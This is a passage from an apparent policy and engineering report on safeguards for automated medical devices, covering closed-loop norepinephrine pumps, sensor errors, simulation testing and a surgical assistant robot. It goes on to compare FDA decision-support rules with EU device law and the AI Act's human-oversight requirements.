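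| A robot cutting tissue | Usually a delay, unless an instrument is holding a blood vessel closed | Stop cutting but keep hold of the tissue |

Even replacing an empty norepinephrine syringe is a delicate task. *Modified Quick Change Method for Norepinephrine Syringe Exchange in Critically Ill Patients* reports a trial of one method at a hospital in Fujieda, Japan. If a drug pump's sensor comes loose, the FDA's example of a fallback is for the pump to continue at a preset level while alerting the user.

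The right fallback also depends on the patient. Sedasys stopped propofol when a patient's breathing failed, which was sensible because its patients were having short examinations and breathing unaided. The automatic sedation system for intensive care instead kept propofol at its latest level and called a nurse when its brain-wave signal became unreliable. This was also sensible, because a patient in intensive care may have a breathing tube and could pull it out on waking suddenly.

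Some devices, such as Sedasys with propofol, may reduce treatment on their own but need a person to increase it. This rule suits a treatment only if too much is far more dangerous than too little. The reverse rule usually suits oxygen in an emergency, when too little is the greater danger. Neither rule suits norepinephrine, because both too much and too little can kill. A pump that could only reduce the dose on its own could not respond if a patient's blood pressure suddenly fell.

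### A pressure sensor 27 centimetres too high

An arterial pressure sensor sits outside the body, connected to the artery by a fluid-filled tube, and should be level with the heart. For every 10 centimetres the sensor is too high, the weight of the fluid lowers the reading by 7.5 mmHg, according to *How to measure blood pressure using an arterial catheter*. A sensor 27 centimetres too high reads about 20 mmHg too low (27 × 0.75). This could happen if staff lower the bed and forget to lower a sensor clipped to a nearby pole.

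An error that large is probably unusual, but smaller ones are common. *Errors in pressure measurements due to changes in pressure transducer levels* reported errors of at least 5 mmHg at 18.7% of the data points from 22 patients during heart surgery. Designers also can't assume that staff will work out the cause. In a German survey of 303 clinicians, mostly nurses, by Coolens, Dubb and colleagues (2026), in *INPRESS*, 77% knew how raising the sensor too far affects the reading. But when asked what pressure the monitor would show with the sensor in two particular positions, only 53% and 15% answered correctly. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, so clinicians may know somewhat more than these figures suggest.

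Felippe and colleagues suggest that checking the pressure wave and handling the line carefully usually reveal errors in arterial pressure readings. Checking the wave alone would not reveal a sensor placed too high, because this shifts the whole wave down without changing its shape. *A Low-power wearable acoustic device for accurate invasive arterial pressure monitoring* notes that no alarm system detects a mismatch between the sensor's height and the patient's.

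Suppose the patient's true mean pressure is 75 mmHg, the target, with norepinephrine running at 5 millilitres an hour. The sensor is now 27 centimetres too high, so it reads 55. Every minute, the controller raises the infusion rate by 1 millilitre an hour until the reading is back at 75, and each increase immediately raises the true pressure by 4 mmHg. After five minutes, the infusion rate has doubled to 10 millilitres an hour and the true pressure is 95, but the monitor shows 75.

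The table shows what different safeguards would do. The dose, the drug's effect and all the settings are illustrative, except the 10 mmHg threshold for comparing the arterial line with an arm cuff. In *Should I Target the Blood Pressure from the Arterial Line*, Zamith, Walker and colleagues (2025) propose this threshold as a reason to investigate.

| Safeguard | What it does | Dose when it acts, or the final dose if it does not (ml an hour) | True pressure (mmHg) |
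|---|---|---|---|
| Dose cap of 12 | Nothing, because the dose never reaches 12 | 10 | 95 |
| Dose cap of 8 | Stops the increase after 3 minutes | 8 | 87 |
| Rate limit of 1 ml an hour every 5 minutes | Delays the full overdose from 5 minutes to 25 | 10 | 95 |
| Alarm after 10 minutes below target | Nothing, because the reading recovers in 5 minutes | 10 | 95 |
| Cuff reading every 5 minutes, with a pause if the two differ by more than 10 | Detects the error at 5 minutes, after the dose has doubled | 10 | 95 |
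| Rate limit and timed alarm | Calls someone at 10 minutes | 7 | 83 |
| Rate limit and cuff check | Pauses increases at 5 minutes | 6 | 79 |

The timed alarm does not work on its own because the controller corrects the false low reading before the alarm can trigger. Slowing the controller keeps the reading low long enough to trigger it. The cuff check works even after the monitor looks normal, because the cuff and monitor readings still differ by 20. But if the sensor were only 7 centimetres too high, the difference would be about 5, which is too small for the check to detect.

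The tighter dose cap limits the harm but can lead to what engineers call windup, in which a PID controller keeps adding up the error while the pump is at its cap. Suppose the controller from the earlier PID example has a cap of 8 and runs for 30 minutes with the misplaced sensor. The reading is stuck at 67, so the controller adds 8 mmHg to its running total every minute. When a nurse lowers the sensor, the reading jumps to 87, but the accumulated error keeps the pump at its cap for about another 11 minutes. The remedy is to stop adding up the error whenever the pump reaches a limit.

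Choosing the dose is also hard once the cuff check has found a discrepancy. Without the rate limit, continuing at the latest dose would maintain the overdose. Returning to the dose from ten minutes earlier would solve the problem here, but could be fatal if the cuff was wrong and the pressure had really fallen. The machine cannot determine which reading is right, so it needs to alert someone. Its message should begin with "check the sensor height" because that check takes only a few seconds.

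A sensor mounted 27 centimetres too low would be more dangerous. It would read 20 mmHg too high, so the controller would reduce the drug until the true pressure fell to 55 mmHg. The patient would need a lower limit on the dose, or a warning that the dose was falling unusually fast, because an upper limit would not prevent this.

### Testing on simulated patients

Manufacturers cannot test every combination of patient and fault on people. The six trials of automatic blood-pressure control that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled included only 106 patients. Simulations can cover thousands of combinations, including ones that would be unethical to create in patients.

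The FDA describes two kinds of testing with simulated patients. In entirely virtual testing, a computer simulates the patient, sensor, controller and pump. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real device treats a simulated patient in real time, which can reveal delays and hardware faults that a virtual test would miss. The FDA expects manufacturers to test a controller on a more realistic patient model than the one they used to design it, because testing on the same model could repeat the designers' mistakes.

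*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers create virtual patients. They can fit a model to measurements from real people, then alter the results or generate new patients with similar characteristics. They can also choose values at random from plausible ranges in published studies. A simulation of automatic insulin delivery, for example, used 300 virtual patients, each described by 13 equations with 26 adjustable values.

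Published studies may give the usual ranges of heart rate and blood volume, but not how the two vary together. If researchers choose each value separately at random, some virtual patients will be physically implausible, and realistic but dangerous combinations may be too rare. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that researchers can remove virtual patients who behave oddly. This is reasonable for impossible patients, but it could also remove the unusual ones most likely to expose a fault.

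Chalumuri, Arabidarrehdor and colleagues (2024), in *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, built a model for testing devices that give fluids automatically. They used 27 sets of measurements from sheep that had lost blood, then checked the model against 12 pigs. The virtual animals that best matched each pig had an average error of less than 12%. This is good evidence that the virtual animals include realistic ones, but not that they include them in realistic proportions. The model doesn't include the effects of blood-pressure drugs, and researchers would have to justify applying it to people.

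The work of Sriram and colleagues shows how much a simulation can differ from a living body. Within about five simulated minutes, their controller had 95% of virtual patients within 5 mmHg of the target. For the same type of controller in the pig given norepinephrine, the figure was only 57%, as noted earlier, and the controller never settled. The two percentages measure different things, and the pig was having surgery during the test. It probably also mattered a great deal that the pig was likely losing blood, while the virtual patients' pressure would have stayed steady without the controller, apart from random noise and, in some runs, two brief disturbances.

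A simulation can include a bleed or a misplaced sensor only if someone thinks to program it. Once they do, they can easily test the controller with the sensor at every height. Simulations are therefore much better at checking known dangers than at finding new ones.

### A robot that stays stopped

Fixed limits can also constrain a machine that relies on learned models. *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that fetches instruments and hands them to a surgeon. The robot uses large AI models to understand speech, plan its tasks and control its movements. It does not operate on the patient, and the team tested it only in simulated surgery.

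The robot has three layers of protection:

1. While it walks, a rule reduces its speed as it approaches the area around the surgeon. At the boundary, the permitted speed is zero.
2. While it hands over an object, an AI model watches the camera images. If the surgeon moves unexpectedly or comes too close, the robot interrupts the handover and backs away. It can continue when the model classifies the situation as safe.
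3. Throughout, a separate supervisor checks for abnormal force, excessive joint speed and persistent shaking against fixed thresholds. If any of them exceeds its threshold, the robot stops and stays stopped until it receives an outside signal to recover.

The third layer follows a simple rule:

Stopped now = fault now, or (stopped a moment ago and no restart signal)

Without the part in brackets, a robot that hit someone could start moving again as soon as the force dropped. The rule also prevents a restart while the fault continues. Engineers can check this rule without understanding how the AI models make plans or move the robot, which is the main advantage of keeping the supervisor separate.

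The supervisor also responded much faster, taking about 20 milliseconds to react to abnormal force, whereas the AI model monitoring the handover took 4.8 seconds to respond to a hazard. At an illustrative speed of 25 centimetres a second, the robot's hand would move 5 millimetres in 20 milliseconds and 1.2 metres in 4.8 seconds. However, the two times start from different events. A force sensor usually responds only after the robot has touched something, so it can limit an injury but not always prevent one.

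When a hazard was outside the cameras' view, the robot responded safely in two of five tests without the supervisor and in all five with it. The result is encouraging, but a supervisor that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all five.

The instrument-passing robot can safely stay stopped because somebody else can pass the instrument. Stopping a norepinephrine pump would be disastrous. The pump can instead keep delivering the drug but stay out of automatic mode until a person turns that mode back on.

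### The cost of too many safeguards

Safeguards sometimes act when nothing is wrong. Felippe and colleagues describe an early system for controlling blood pressure during caesarean sections. Staff had to interrupt it in 7 of 60 patients because monitoring failed, usually because shivering disturbed the arm cuff. Stopping was probably right, since the controller had no reliable reading, but the patients lost the benefit of automatic control.

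The cuff check in the worked example could cause many more interruptions. Zamith and colleagues cite a study of patients with sepsis in which cuff and arterial line readings differed by at least 10 mmHg, enough to change treatment, in 21% of patients on drugs to raise blood pressure and 3% of those not on them. The check would therefore interrupt treatment most often in the patients who need the pump. If one patient in 100 had a badly misplaced sensor, the check might interrupt treatment in about 20 others to find that one. Some of those interruptions would reveal other problems, such as a faulty cuff, but many would not improve the patient's treatment.

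A needless pause could also be dangerous. In another study cited by Zamith and colleagues, cuffs read an average of 13 mmHg higher than the arterial line in patients with low blood pressure. If a patient's pressure has fallen to 55 mmHg and the arterial line shows this correctly, but the cuff shows 68, the check would stop the pump from increasing the drug just when the patient needs more. It therefore seems better for the first discrepancy to slow the increases and prompt a nurse to check the sensor. The pump could stop increasing the dose if the discrepancy persists and the dose is already high.

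Frequent false alarms make real ones easier to ignore, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Felippe and colleagues recommend ranking alarms by urgency. A pump should probably use different sounds for "cuff reading missed" and "maximum dose reached, pressure still falling". It also helps to sound an alarm only after a problem has lasted a short time, as with the pressure alarms in the Hypotension Prediction Index study. However, the delay uses up time that staff may need.

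Sudden handovers are the hardest drawback of limits to avoid, because limits tend to take effect when a sensor has failed or the patient is getting worse. The clinician must then take over a difficult case with no recent practice at adjusting the dose. Designers can make the handover less abrupt by having the device warn staff as it approaches a limit and make smaller, slower adjustments before control passes to the clinician. The FDA recommends that the device display at handover why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how the vital signs have changed.

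Nobody yet knows how well these measures work for blood-pressure pumps. Felippe and colleagues found that studies often describe overrides, alarms and takeovers without measuring them. They want researchers to report how often staff take over, why, and how quickly they respond to alarms. The FDA already recommends that devices log each change of mode and count clinicians' interventions, so manufacturers could supply much of this information.

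## American and European rules on decision support and human oversight

The safeguards in the previous section apply to machines that treat patients by themselves. Much medical AI only gives advice, and in the United States some of that software is not regulated as a device. That depends heavily on whether a clinician has the information and time to check the advice. European law treats nearly all such software as medical devices. From August 2028, makers of most AI devices will also have to ensure that a person can understand, override and stop the devices.

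### Four criteria for unregulated advice

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care. In 2016, Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

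1. **Inputs:** it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. **Recommendation:** it offers a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgement.
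4. **Review:** it lets the professional independently check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The inputs criterion separates raw data from conclusions someone has already drawn. A program that summarises a radiologist's written findings can be exempt, but one that measures a lump on the scan cannot. Repeated measurements are harder to classify. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and counts hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but not a patient's average number of steps a day.

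Software can meet the recommendation criterion by listing and ranking several options. Advice for patients does not qualify, so an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes is a device.

For the review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also alert the clinician when data are missing. In one FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but clinicians cannot see which parts of the patient's record it uses or which of them influenced the recommendation.

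This criterion is about whether clinicians can check the advice and does not guarantee that they will. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test how people use their software. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians often followed wrong advice that they were free to reject, and explanations did not reliably help. A program could therefore meet every criterion for exemption and still mislead many of its users. However, the law lets the US health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

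### The same heart score with a shorter deadline

The FDA's examples show how much depends on the purpose of a calculation:

| What the software predicts | What it uses | Does the FDA enforce device rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Future heart trouble | Weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart | No |
| Heart trouble in the next 24 hours | The same | Yes |
| Death or complications within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | The patient's clinical details and published evidence | No |
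| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate action | Near real-time measurements of the body | Yes |

The long-term heart score is legally a device because it gives one specific output instead of a list of options, which fails the recommendation criterion. The FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules for software like this, a policy called enforcement discretion.

The 24-hour score could use the same data and almost the same formula as the long-term score. But agency staff explained that the 24-hour score fails the review criterion at a public meeting for manufacturers in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). A doctor told that a patient may have a heart attack tonight has to decide quickly whether to admit them, while a doctor discussing long-term risk can look up the study behind the score before the next appointment.

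The FDA may be too cautious about which decisions it counts as time-critical. A doctor could read a one-page explanation in ten minutes, and often has that long when the danger is hours away. The agency also treats software that uses daily measurements to predict hospital admission for heart failure as supporting time-critical decisions, even though the admission might be days away. But a developer cannot know whether the doctor will have ten free minutes, especially in a crowded emergency department.

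The program that predicts death during surgery analyses a stream of measurements, which the inputs criterion forbids. It is also meant to prompt immediate action, which leaves little time for review.

### Why most operating-room AI fails twice

The same two problems affect most of the live systems described earlier. The table applies the FDA's criteria to them.

| Software | Images or signals it analyses | Time to check its basis |
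|---|---|---|
| Coloured zones on surgical video | Live video | Little while the surgeon is cutting |
| TruDi | A scan and signals from a magnetic sensor | Little while the instrument is moving |
| Hypotension Prediction Index | The arterial pressure wave | About two and a half minutes in the Amsterdam study |
| Polyp detection | Live video | Often enough to look at the polyp again |

Fixing one problem would not exempt the software. Even if a surgeon paused for five minutes to consider a coloured zone, the program would still be analysing video. The FDA would probably accept a single blood pressure reading typed in by an anaesthetist as medical information, but a program that used it to recommend an immediate drug dose would still leave the anaesthetist no time to review the recommendation.

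Polyp detection software probably fails the FDA's criteria for non-device decision support only because of its inputs and outputs. The FDA's closest example is software that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses their severity, and the agency does not list lack of time among the reasons it fails. An endoscopist can hold the endoscope still and look again to check whether the area the software marked contains a polyp, but can't tell from this why the software marked it.

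A blood-pressure pump that adjusts its own dose is further still from the exemption, because it acts instead of making a recommendation.

### What the FDA loosened

The FDA published its new guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria, which are set by law, did not change. The main change is that the FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

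The agency also stopped considering time pressure under the recommendation criterion and now considers it only under the review criterion. The new tolerance for software that gives a single answer therefore does not extend to emergencies, because the software must still meet all the other criteria, and software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion.

There is a good case for loosening the rule. If a patient's symptoms and test results clearly point to one treatment, software that adds two inferior options to avoid regulation gives worse advice. A small developer may also abandon a useful tool if the tool has to go through the same process as AI that reads brain scans. Reviewing simple risk scores leaves the FDA less time for software that guides surgery, and this matters more after the agency's recent staff losses.

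Clinicians may rely too much on a single answer, whereas seeing a list at least reminds them that other diagnoses are possible. Tolerating a single answer also depends on a judgement that the software may get wrong. In one FDA example, a program shows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the program has overlooked a rare disease, it will show only one diagnosis when the doctor most needs to see another.

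### Is the evidence on automation bias thin?

The FDA justifies its rule on time pressure by saying that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Critics say the agency has little evidence for this, and the guidance cites only one source, a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings for an aeronautics conference.

The evidence for automation bias goes well beyond one old paper, as the mammogram experiments described earlier show. But those experiments did not test whether urgency makes the bias worse, so the critics have a point about that narrower claim.

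The rule still makes sense whether or not urgency makes people more trusting. The law requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and someone with 30 seconds to act can't read about how developers tested an algorithm. Better evidence would help most with intermediate cases, such as the 24-hour heart score, where the FDA has to guess how much time clinicians need for that review.

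### Clearance by comparison with an earlier product

Once software counts as a device, its route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar product is already on sale. Most AI devices reach the market through *clearance*, also called the 510(k) process, in which the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

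If a new kind of device has low or moderate risk and no predicate, the FDA can create a category for it through the De Novo process. The Hypotension Prediction Index went through this process in 2018, and later products can use it as a predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Sedasys, the sedation machine, needed this approval.

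Comparing a new device with its predicate saves companies from repeating studies whose answers are already known, but it can let performance decline gradually. Suppose each new detection program is allowed to find up to 2 percentage points fewer polyps than its predicate, because a test cannot prove that two programs are exactly equal. If the original finds 95%, a program five generations later could find 85% without any company breaking the rule. Regulators can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum detection rate.

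Clearance also does not always require a study in patients. TruDi's 2023 version had none, and recalls are more common among AI devices without clinical studies, as described earlier. Even if a laboratory comparison shows that two displays are accurate, it cannot show whether surgeons notice when one of them is wrong.

### Changing the algorithm after clearance

AI developers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new FDA submission. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

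A plan for a polyp detector might let the company retrain it on video from new cameras if the new version finds at least 95% of polyps in a test set and draws no more false boxes than before. The plan would not cover adding a feature that labels polyps as harmless, because that would give the endoscopist a new kind of advice with new risks.

The company needs to design the test as carefully as the change. Suppose a new version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 independent versions like this, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for the final version.

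Systems that keep learning during use are harder to regulate, because their own advice can distort what they learn. If a polyp detector treats every area the endoscopist leaves alone as healthy, it will learn to classify polyps they both missed as normal tissue. A program that predicts low blood pressure could learn to treat correct warnings as false alarms when the anaesthetist acted in time to prevent the drop.

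The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering many industries, requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. Like the American plans, it also lets developers specify changes in advance. If the original assessment covered such a change, the change does not count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment.

Under either arrangement, a surgeon who has learned that a program performs poorly in smoke may be wrong about its weaknesses after an update. Companies could reduce this risk by releasing updates at set times and telling users what has changed, instead of letting a system change itself between operations.

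### How European device law classifies software

In Europe, software intended to help diagnose or treat patients is generally a medical device, even if a clinician can easily check its advice. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, sorts devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest risk). Rule 11 of the regulation covers most software, and a separate rule covers closed-loop treatment.

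| What the device does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | IIb |
| The same, where a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Treats the patient and largely determines that treatment from its own measurements, as closed-loop systems do | III |
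| Other software | I |

Software in class IIa or higher needs an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to inspect devices. For most class I software, the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the rules.

This assessment also determines whether the strictest parts of the AI Act apply. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. The FDA does not enforce device rules for the long-term heart score, but in Europe the score would be at least class IIa and therefore high-risk if it uses AI.

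A proposed rewrite of Rule 11 would classify software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output influences care, according to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*. Software for conditions that are not serious could fall to class I, where it would not need independent assessment. It would then also stop being high-risk under the AI Act's current definition, so the Act's oversight requirements would no longer apply. Surgical software would stay in the higher classes because its errors can do serious harm.

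### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers (usually the manufacturers) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
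- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the device or specify measures for the hospital to take. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

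The words "safe state" matter in medicine because switching off some treatments could kill the patient.

Being "aware" of automation bias is a weaker protection, since wrong advice misled even the specially trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. The power to override also protects little when the person sees no reason to use it, such as when a navigation display shows a plausible but wrong position.

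Article 14 would be more useful if notified bodies asked for evidence that supervisors catch errors. They have grounds to ask, because the article requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A manufacturer could insert faults into a simulated operation and measure how many the surgeon corrects in time, much as the FDA recommends for closed-loop devices whose safety depends on a user intervening.

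### Postponed until August 2028

None of these high-risk requirements applies to medical devices yet. They were due in August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by a year. Lawmakers' reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies needed to assess AI. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July.

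| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New EU product liability rules begin to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where device law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin to apply to AI in medical devices |

The 2027 deadline could directly affect human oversight. The omnibus lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where device law gives equal or better protection, and that range includes Article 14, on human oversight. Device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, but it has nothing as specific as Article 14's list, so the Commission would have to justify treating the two as equivalent.

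A grace period creates a larger gap. If a company sells the first unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A hospital could buy a surgical robot in 2033 that never had to comply with Article 14, provided its design had not changed significantly since 2028. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes critics who expect companies to rush risky products to market before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030, which may include systems for some public hospitals.

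That rush is less likely for medical devices than for hiring software, for example, because a notified body must still assess the devices under device law. But the grace period could discourage improvements. A company that significantly redesigns an old system has to meet all the new requirements, so it may prefer to leave a mediocre model unchanged.

The omnibus also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to help their staff understand it, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Hospitals will still have to choose competent supervisors for high-risk devices once Article 26 applies.

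Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that lawmakers changed too little. In her view, the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the omnibus mostly delayed those demands. She is right that a delay does not remove any overlap between the two laws. Whether the overlap is excessive depends on what the Commission decides by August 2027 and on a second reform.

### Should device law replace the AI Act?

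In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would take most medical AI out of the AI Act's direct reach by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and lawmakers have to write any AI requirements into the product's own law.

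According to MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, Parliament had already sought something similar during the omnibus negotiations, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted both laws to keep applying. The final omnibus moved machinery to Section B, but not medical devices.

Manufacturers favour the move. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that device assessors are better placed to judge AI in its clinical context, and that the same requirements could go into device law. This is sensible in principle, because applying a rule about stopping a machine safely requires knowing what happens to a patient when, for example, an infusion stops.

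Doctors' organisations are more sceptical. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants the AI Act to keep applying and says the Commission can deal with overlaps through guidance. The German Medical Association (2026) points to Article 26, under which hospitals must assign human oversight, control the data that go into the system, and monitor and report incidents. It doubts that adding technical requirements for devices would protect patients as well as these duties do. Even if a manufacturer designs a good override, only the hospital can make sure that its user has the training and time to use it, or that the pressure sensor is at the right height.

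Timing is another problem. The omnibus requires the Commission to write AI requirements for machinery that apply by August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry group that supports moving medical devices to Section B, asks lawmakers to clarify the timeline for these devices' AI requirements too. MedTech Europe also acknowledges the concern that the transition might leave a period when neither set of rules clearly applies.

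On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write AI rules tailored to medical devices. But it also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which would address much of the German doctors' objection. The committee would let manufacturers make certain updates without repeating the whole assessment, which could help developers who retrain their models.

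TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those checks, but the warning may still be right. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text before the reform can become law. Until they do, medical devices stay in Section A, with the high-risk requirements due in August 2028.

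### Liability for defective software

Unlike safety rules, which apply before an injury, liability rules determine who pays after one. A new EU directive on product liability covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by their updates or by a failure to provide updates needed for safety. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider how any ability to keep learning affects it.

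The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant information if a patient presents a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. These powers could matter in disputes like the TruDi lawsuits, where companies hold much of the technical evidence.

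Postponing the AI Act may weaken one of these protections, which requires courts to presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. If the grace period exempted a robot with no workable override, a patient hurt by it could not rely on Article 14 and would have to rely on device law or prove the defect another way.

The directive leaves national negligence law to decide how much blame a clinician bears for failing to override the machine. Naming a human supervisor does not necessarily transfer the manufacturer's responsibility to that person.

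### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain regulates medical software under rules based on older EU directives, which put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, while Northern Ireland follows current EU device law. British regulators also accept many devices that have passed European assessment, so changes to EU rules affect what British hospitals can buy.

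The regulator, the MHRA, is developing its approach partly through AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on difficult cases. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the programme has highlighted problems in deciding when AI is a medical device, defining its intended purpose and managing it as it changes. The MHRA also published guidance in July on software that listens to appointments and drafts notes.

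NICE, which advises the British health service on spending, sets some of the clearest British conditions on human oversight. It requires that polyp-detection software not replace the endoscopist's own review. This requirement applies to how hospitals use the software, which a manufacturer cannot fully control.

### Reviewing the advice or stopping the machine

The FDA uses its review criterion to decide whether software needs regulating at all. If a clinician cannot check the basis for the software's advice, the FDA has to check the product instead. In Europe, by contrast, Article 14 requires human control of devices that are already regulated.

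| Case | Can the clinician review the basis for the advice? | Can the clinician override or stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term heart score | Yes, if the developer explains it well | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Hypotension Prediction Index | Hardly, with minutes to act and a secret formula | Yes, by not treating |
| Automatic norepinephrine pump | Not for each dose | Yes, if someone notices and can take over safely |
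| Polyp that the detection software missed | There is no advice to review | The endoscopist can find it unaided, but nothing prompts them to look |

The American approach is better suited to software that gives advice. It leaves simple tools unregulated and reflects the fact that a clinician's approval means little without time to think. But it is only a way of classifying software, and the FDA's more detailed guidance on supervising closed-loop devices is not binding.

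The European approach is better suited to machines that act, because nobody can review the reasoning behind a dose that changes every few seconds. A person can still stop the pump or take over, and the law will require the manufacturer to make that possible. The approach adds little for simple advice, since a doctor can already ignore a heart score.

Neither approach addresses polyps that the software misses. Regulators could ask manufacturers to measure how often clinicians find what the software misses, both when they use it and when they work without it.
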